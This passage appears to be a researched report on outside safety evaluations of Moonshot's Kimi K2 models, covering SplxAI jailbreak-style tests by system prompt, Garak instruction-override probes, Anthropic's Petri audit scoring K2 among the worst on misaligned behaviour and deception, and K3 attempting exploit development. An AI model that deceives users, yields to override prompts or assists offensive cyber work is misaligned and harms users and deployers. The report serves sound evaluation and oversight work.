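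Moonshot also released Kimi-K2-Base, which lacks the later training that taught K2 to resist adversarial prompts. Bai and colleagues tested Base on general knowledge, programming, mathematics and Chinese. Their safety table covers only Kimi-K2-Instruct, so its passing rates don't show how Base behaves. A base model is harder to use than a finished assistant, but a developer who turns Base into one has to supply any safety training, which the licence doesn't require.

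Moonshot chose to release the base version of Kimi K2, whereas Alibaba had not published the base version of Qwen3-235B-A22B. Bai and colleagues therefore had to compare Kimi-K2-Base with an older and smaller Qwen model. With Moonshot's matching pair of models from before and after the later training, researchers can study what that training changed.

Even the safeguards in Kimi-K2-Instruct last only as long as the person running the model wants to keep them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made this point about open-weight models generally in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese company's model. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 withstood hostile prompts, but cautioned that people who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. Prompt tests alone can therefore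 understate how easily someone could misuse the model. The same limitation applies to Moonshot's passing rates, which come from tests of an unmodified K2.

### What openness makes possible

CAISI's evaluation also illustrates the best argument for releasing weights. Its staff downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. A developer cannot watch such tests or alter the model partway through, and other laboratories can repeat them with the same files. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check its own setup. By contrast, its capability tests of leading American models used versions that had some safeguards switched off and are not available to the public.

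Because the weights are public, outsiders can examine K2's internal workings as well as its answers, whether or not Moonshot welcomes what they find. This partly makes up for Moonshot's thin published safety evaluation, although outsiders can only do this testing after the release.

Openness also gives users control over their data. When OpenAI announced plans for an open model of its own, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, mentioned customers who wanted to fine-tune a model for special tasks, run it on their own premises or keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). K2 is large for such purposes, but Willison passed on a report that the 4-bit version ran on two Mac computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A hospital or law firm with suitable machines could use K2 without sending documents to Moonshot.

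James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned in Scientific American that an open-weight release can still leave a model's data and development history hidden, and that users might not know whether it sends their data elsewhere. The second risk is greater for a model built to use tools, because an agent with internet access can transmit data, while a file of weights can't do so by itself. Moonshot has not disclosed the sources of K2's training text, which limits what even a thorough inspection of the weights can establish.

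### OpenAI's delay in the same week

Within a day of K2's release, OpenAI postponed its own open-weight model, which it had planned to publish the following week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

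OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that someone would modify the model for harm and tested how capable it could become in biology and cybersecurity. Their modified versions were less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. They write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

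Moonshot reported no such test for K2. When anyone can alter a model's weights, what it can do matters more than whether it refuses. A weakness of OpenAI's comparison with other open models is that each new release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could add up to a large increase in risk without any one developer appearing responsible.

The two companies' commercial positions also differed. OpenAI kept its most advanced models closed and did not depend on gpt-oss for income, so a few weeks' delay did it relatively little harm. Moonshot was releasing its flagship in the hope of recovering lost ground. OpenAI felt some of the same pressure. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, calls gpt-oss a strategic response to growing open-source competition and names the Kimi models among the Chinese releases that followed DeepSeek's R1.

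## What outside testers found

SplxAI, also known as SPLX, published an early outside test of Kimi K2, *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes*, on 17 July 2025, six days after the weights were released and eleven days before the technical report. K2's scores in this test were far lower than the passing rates Moonshot later published, and they depended heavily on the system prompt.

A system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions, which might tell a bank's assistant to discuss only the bank's products and never reveal account details. SplxAI tested K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with no system prompt, with a basic one of the kind a software company might write, and with a "hardened" one. SplxAI's own tool produces the hardened version by rewriting the system prompt in response to the model's earlier failures.

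| Score (%) | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No system prompt** | | | |
| Kimi K2 | 1.55 | 4.47 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.63 | 39.72 | 0.00 |
| **Basic system prompt** | | | |
| Kimi K2 | 44.56 | 65.08 | 72.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.98 | 99.20 | 93.81 |
| **Hardened system prompt** | | | |
| Kimi K2 | 59.52 | 82.70 | 86.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.69 | 98.77 | 92.97 |

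SplxAI concluded that K2 was not ready for safe deployment even with hardening. The firm sells the hardening tool, so it gains if models look unsafe without the tool and safer with it. In its post, SplxAI doesn't include the test set, give the number of prompts, or say whether it tried the hardened prompt on new attacks. If the tool already had access to the attacks used in the final test, the hardened scores would overstate the protection.

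Most of K2's improvement came from the basic prompt, which raised its security score by 43 points and its safety score by 61. Hardening added another 15 points on security and 18 on safety. It halved K2's gap with Claude on safety but left the security gap at about 24 points.

One of SplxAI's main claims contradicts its own table. The firm writes that Claude with no prompt outperformed K2's hardened safety baseline, but Claude scored 39.72 per cent on safety without a prompt, while K2 scored 82.70 per cent with the hardened one. The table does show that Claude with a basic prompt beat K2 with a hardened prompt on all three measures.

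### Why the scores are so far from Moonshot's

In Moonshot's tests, K2 passed most cases in every category when the prompts were plain. Outside testers gave it a security score of only 1.55 per cent, but the two sets of tests probably measured different things.

Moonshot's and SplxAI's results differ partly because of the prompts. Moonshot's plain prompts include many direct requests that a trained model easily recognises as harmful. A security firm may choose mainly attacks that have worked before, which would lower every model's score. Claude's score of 34.63 per cent suggests that SplxAI's set was hard.

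The scoring method can make an even larger difference. Suppose a model responds safely to 80 per cent of attempts at an attack, and a tester makes 20 independent attempts. The model scores 80 per cent if the tester counts each response separately, but has only about a 1 per cent chance (0.8²⁰) of passing if it must withstand all 20 attempts. This is only an illustration, because SplxAI doesn't explain which method it used.

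The third reason is the system prompt. Both models scored zero for business alignment without one, presumably because they had no business rules to follow. Missing instructions may also have caused them to fail some of the security tests. Moonshot's published settings don't mention a system prompt, so it isn't clear which of SplxAI's configurations comes closest to Moonshot's.

For these reasons the gap between K2 and Claude on the same tests is more informative than K2's score alone. SplxAI's results suggest that K2 was well behind at least one closed model, although nobody outside the firm can repeat the test exactly.

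### Automated scans of the September update

The AI Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of faults in AI systems, includes scan results for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, the update that Moonshot released in September 2025. The scanner, Garak, automatically sends a model a batch of prompts (a probe) and checks the answers with a program called a detector. The scans ran on a copy of the model hosted by the American company Together AI and are dated 20 February 2026 in the database.

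Scores varied widely between probes. AVID (2026) reports 227 passes out of 256, or 88.7 per cent, on a probe that tries to override the model's instructions and make it produce a hostile message. It also reports 23 passes out of 25 on a probe that generates attacks to draw out toxic language. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true pass rate on that second probe runs from about 74 to 99 per cent.

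The worst of these results, 7 passes out of 56 in AVID, comes from a probe on topics close to blocked keywords. The detector for this probe checks for the wording of a refusal and counts any answer without it as a failure, so a model can fail by giving a harmless, sensible answer about a sensitive subject. Someone would have to read the 49 failed answers to learn how many were dangerous.

Because Garak is public, other people can run the same probes. The scans don't compare the September model with the July one, so they can't show whether the update made K2 safer.

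### Behaviour as an agent

Moonshot tested K2's safety through chat, although it had built the model to use tools. Anthropic came closer to testing K2 in its intended role when it included the model in a trial of Petri, its open-source auditing tool. Petri works with three models:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation or behaviour to explore.
2. An auditor model builds the scenario, plays the user and invents the tools and their results, while the target model responds over many turns.
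3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or praise.

Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. K2 was among the four worst on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour, alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. These four scored between about 0.42 and 0.44, while the best models scored about 0.15 (lower is better). K2 also came near the top for deceiving users, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all the deception scores were below about 0.08, so the differences were small in absolute terms. K2 was not among the worst models for sycophancy or for encouraging delusions.

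Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score. Anthropic calls the evaluation "very provisional" and acknowledges that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it is being tested complicates comparisons. The company identifies Moonshot's model only as "Kimi K2", so it may have tested either the July or the September version.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri as a tool first meant to find examples of harmful behaviour, which researchers later extended to measure how often such behaviour occurs. The paper reports that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it is given. So although K2 did much worse than the best models on the same 111 instructions, its score of 0.43 doesn't mean that it misbehaves in 43 per cent of real tasks.

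### Flattery and delusional users

K2's most favourable outside results concern users who are losing touch with reality. In one experiment, xAI's Grok-4 played nine people with worsening symptoms of psychosis, sent 12 messages as each character to each of 11 models, and graded the answers. One character begins with a curiosity about prime numbers and ends by planning to sell the family house to publicise a theory that predicts everything. K2 rejected the delusions more firmly than any other model. DeepSeek-V3, whose architecture K2 largely shares, did worst and at times encouraged the characters to harm themselves. The contrast suggests that later training influences this behaviour more than architecture does.

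K2 could be blunt when it rejected what users said, whereas therapists are advised to show gentle curiosity about a person's distress rather than flatly contradict them. It also sometimes talked as if it had a human past, citing things colleagues or teachers had supposedly told it. A vulnerable user could take such remarks as evidence that they were talking to a real person.

Spiral-Bench, a similar test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. K2 plays the user, a trusting "seeker" who is easily drawn into conspiracy theories and wild ideas. *Kimi K2 personal review, part 1*, an essay by a user of the model, reports that K2 ranked fifth overall when it was the model being tested. The reviewer found Gemini 2.5 Pro as sycophantic as GPT-4.1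 and put K2 "in a different league".

K2's training rubrics penalised flattery and favoured a direct tone. This could explain both its resistance to delusions and its bluntness, but no experiment has isolated the rubrics' effect.

### Criticism of the safety section

Little published criticism specifically addresses the technical report's safety section. SplxAI's post, the harshest assessment of K2's safety, came out before the report. Most reviews of the release focused on K2's abilities, training method and price.

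The most relevant objection comes from Wallace and colleagues, who write that developers of open-weight models have usually estimated harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. They see a "key flaw" in this practice because it covers only the released version of the model. They don't single out Moonshot, but Moonshot evaluated Kimi K2 this way.

Their paper also includes a measure of K2's ability in biology, which Moonshot's report lacks. They used K2 as one of several open-weight baselines for gpt-oss. K2 performed about as well on a test of tacit biological knowledge as the version of gpt-oss they had retrained to maximize its ability in biology, but gpt-oss did significantly better on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

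Wallace and colleagues did not give K2 this extra training or web browsing, and they acknowledge that this underestimates the worst that the other open models could do. K2 came out too late to be included in the same paper's external biosecurity tests. The results show that K2 had substantial biological knowledge for an open model in mid-2025, but they don't establish whether it could help a novice cause harm.

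### Political censorship in K2 Thinking

There appears to be no comparable government evaluation of the original K2, so the most detailed official results are for its successors. Moonshot trained each of those models further or built it anew, so a weakness in one is a reason to check K2 for it but doesn't show that K2 has it.

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published its findings in December. Unlike the July K2, this model reasons at length before it answers. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, it solved 50.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 65.6 per cent for GPT-5 and 36.7 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, another cybersecurity test, it scored 40 per cent, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent.

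CAISI also asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and calculated what share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26 per cent in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored model CAISI had tested. In English it was 7 per cent, and in Spanish and Arabic the model showed very little censorship.

Part of such a gap may have nothing to do with Moonshot. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions and finds that all of them refuse more often in Chinese. However, the difference between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the difference between languages, and shrank on less sensitive questions. The study measured refusals, response length and accuracy, whereas CAISI measured agreement with the party's positions,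 so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Moonshot's own tests of the original K2, released in July, included a plugin for political opinions, but Moonshot did not publish that plugin's result or separate results for English and Chinese. It is therefore still unclear how heavily the model is censored, and CAISI's findings are a good reason to test it in Chinese.

### Weapons requests and Kimi K2.5

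Yong and colleagues published an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in April 2026. They found that K2.5 refused far fewer weapons-related requests than two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Petri was one component of the evaluation, according to *Audit tools of the trade*.

The finding concerns a later model, so it doesn't give a refusal rate for K2. But it makes the lack of separate weapons results in the K2 report more important, because those results could show whether the July model was already weak in this area.

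### Offensive cyber work and Kimi K3

The clearest official finding about a Kimi model's safeguards comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by the British and American government institutes. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive operations.

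K3 scored 32 per cent on 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field, scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable models reached on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there would not carry over to a well-defended company.

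As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the American closed models ran with some safeguards switched off, so the scores don't show whether the public versions would have refused the same work. The institutes also describe the assessment as preliminary, and they could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted.

K3 is a much larger model that came out a year after K2, so its success on the simulated network doesn't show what K2 could do. The finding about safeguards is more relevant to K2, because Moonshot never reported whether K2 would refuse offensive work when given the tools to do it.

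A model's safety results may depend on how it is run. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 in two setups. One used Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and the provider's filter on. The other ran the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no such filter. The safety results differed, but because the host, the reasoning and the filter all changed together, the comparison can't show which mattered most. The same caution applies to K2, whose testers also accessed the model in different ways.
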